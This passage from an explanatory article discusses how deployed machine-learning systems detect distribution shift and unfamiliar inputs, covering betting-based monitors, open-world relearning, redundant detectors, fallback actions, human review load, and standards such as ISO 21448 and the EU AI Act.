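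$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

If nothing has changed, r averages about zero and wealth grows by about one unit per input on average, whatever bets the monitor places. A false alarm at a wealth of 1,000 therefore takes at least about 1,000 inputs on average. This guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments. If a change makes r equal 0.4 every time and λ is 0.5, wealth passes 1,000 after 29 inputs. A service with a million inputs a day would need a far higher alarm level, since a level of 1,000 could cause about a thousand false alarms a day.

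The adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones in restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bird had a yellow beak, so its alarms came with a possible explanation. But the artificial changes were large, such as an increase in the share of birds with yellow beaks from 17% to 64%. In the hospital data, the monitors detected a software update that many of the doctors thought had improved the notes.

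An alarm that detects a change does not necessarily detect harm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical test based on betting to check whether a system's risk of error has exceeded a limit, and includes outlier detection among its examples. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has a similar aim, and its alarms can lead an operator to stop and retrain the system. Measuring errors normally requires correct labels for at least some inputs, which operators often don't have.

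All these monitors check for changes from a baseline. If 0.1% of inputs already came from unknown categories when the operator collected the calibration data, and that share stays the same, no alarm should sound.

### Learning the new categories

An operator who knows that something is new can teach it to the system. This open-world learning cycle has four steps: detect unfamiliar inputs, select some for inspection, have people label them, and update the system. Dietterich considers a new category an easy case because the remedy is to collect examples and retrain.

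Dietterich's own insect project shows where the cycle can fail. The classifier was trained to recognize 54 groups of freshwater insects, but the United States has about 1,200 species. In 2011, at the threshold where the error rates for new and known groups were equal, both were an estimated 20%, which Dietterich considered unusable. Given 1,000 specimens, 100 of them new, such a detector would send an entomologist 80 new specimens and 180 known ones, and would assign the other 20 new specimens to known groups.

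How much those 20 misses matter depends on how they are distributed across species. If the detector missed each specimen independently with a probability of 20%, a new species with ten specimens would go unnoticed only once in ten million times. But if all 20 belong to two species that look like known ones, the entomologist never sees either species, and further rounds of the cycle won't add them. The operator might see the measured error rate fall, because only species the detector could already reject get labels. If the operator also retrains on the system's accepted labels, the missed specimens become training examples of the wrong species.

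Checking a random sample of accepted inputs avoids this bias but finds few unknowns when they are rare. Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*, automate the search. They put a random sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment into a temporary extra class and add it to the training data. They then repeatedly train a model on part of the combined data and use it to classify the rest. The model should assign most inputs from known classes to those classes, while inputs that stay in the extra class become training examples of "unknown".

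This can recover unknowns that the original detector accepted, without human labels, but only if they form clusters separate from the known classes. Too small a sample may contain too few unknowns, while too large a sample can cause known inputs to be classified as unknown. It wouldn't help with a new insect that the features don't distinguish from a known one.

A successful update turns an unknown unknown into a known class, or into a known unknown if the operator only wants to reject it. As the experiments on training with negatives showed, this may do little for other new categories. Updates can also take a lot of work. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) say in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that adding a new scenario to a safety-critical system means returning to its specification and revising the documents that argue it is safe. Lakkaraju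 and colleagues suggest stopping the model from answering in any region where a search has found errors, which takes less work.

### Restricting where the system works

Some unknown inputs will get through whatever the operator does, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage. One way is to restrict the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work. A car built for European roads need not recognise Chinese traffic signs if it never leaves Europe. But as Hodge and colleagues point out, the model may not have learned to recognise a rare European sign with few training images, even though that sign is inside the domain. Restrictions on weather also require the car to detect when it has left its domain, which is another detection problem.

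Designers of safety-critical systems also put margins around known hazards, such as a two-metre gap between a car and pedestrians. Near misses can then reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, provided that the system records them properly. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who jumps out of a car's way. The car records a gap of two metres and therefore no problem, even though the gap was that wide only because the pedestrian jumped.

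### Adding an independent check

Operators can add a second detector and reject any input that either one flags. This helps most when the second detector misses different unknowns from the first. If each misses 20% of unknowns independently, only 4% get past both. If both miss the same 10% of unknowns and their other misses are independent, about 11% get past both, even though each still misses 20% overall. If each wrongly rejects 5% of known inputs independently, together they wrongly reject almost 10%.

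Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to fail on the same inputs. Pairing a camera with a distance sensor works better, because the sensor can detect an obstacle without identifying it. In the San Francisco crash, a check on wheel rotation finally stopped the car.

### Choosing what happens after a rejection

The usefulness of a rejection depends on what the system does next. ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines a fallback for automated vehicles as a response that either continues the driving task or brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition". No single action is always safest. Pulling over is sensible after many failures, but a car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while doing so. In Tempe, a rule that treated every unidentified object as a person who might move would have been safer than one that treated it as stationary. The same rule would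 also make a car brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Human review is a fallback when a decision can wait, but false rejections in the image service would keep about 105 people busy. An operator with a fixed staff has to raise the threshold so that fewer inputs are rejected. With a better detector (an AUROC of 0.95 and equal spreads) and ten reviewers who can each check 480 inputs a day, the operator could reject only about 0.44% of known inputs, and the detector would catch about 385 of the 1,000 daily unknowns. Catching 752 would take about 106 reviewers. Even with ten, only one rejection in twelve would be a real unknown, so reviewers could easily get used to approving everything.

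Review works better when rejected inputs are few or each one matters a lot. It doesn't work for decisions that can't wait. Jafarzadeh and colleagues note that robots and vehicles process inputs too quickly for human oversight, and in Tempe the operator had only seconds to react.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles, addresses situations that nobody foresaw. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that isn't broken but whose specification or performance is inadequate. For example, it applies when a working camera fails to recognise an overturned lorry. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faulty cameras.

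The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers test the known ones directly and must separately evaluate the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, summarises the goal as proving that a vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown unsafe ones. The evidence can include simulations, long-term road tests and monitoring of vehicles after sale.

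Whether a risk is "sufficiently low" depends on an acceptance criterion, which may be a number, such as one accident in a given distance, or a qualitative judgement. If the criterion is one accident per 10 million kilometres, the rule of three implies that a manufacturer would need about 30 million kilometres without an accident to support it with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars that each drove 300 kilometres a day would take nearly three years to cover that distance. Strictly, the result would apply only to that version of the software, on roads like those in the test. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) examines how the standard requires or suggests such calculations and proposes improvements to its terms and guidance.

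This approach avoids one difficulty with benchmarks. Nobody has to list the unknown scenarios, because the car encounters them on the road at their natural frequency. But the test can't show how a car would behave in a scenario too rare to occur during it, and Hodge and colleagues doubt that probabilistic assessment can cover the long tail of such scenarios well.

The European Union's AI Act addresses unforeseen inputs only indirectly, and mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. As adopted in 2024, its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. It sets no maximum unknown acceptance rate. Article 9 requires providers to analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which excludes most unknown unknowns. It also requires them to evaluate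 other risks that emerge from monitoring after release, but this covers only the failures that the monitoring detects.
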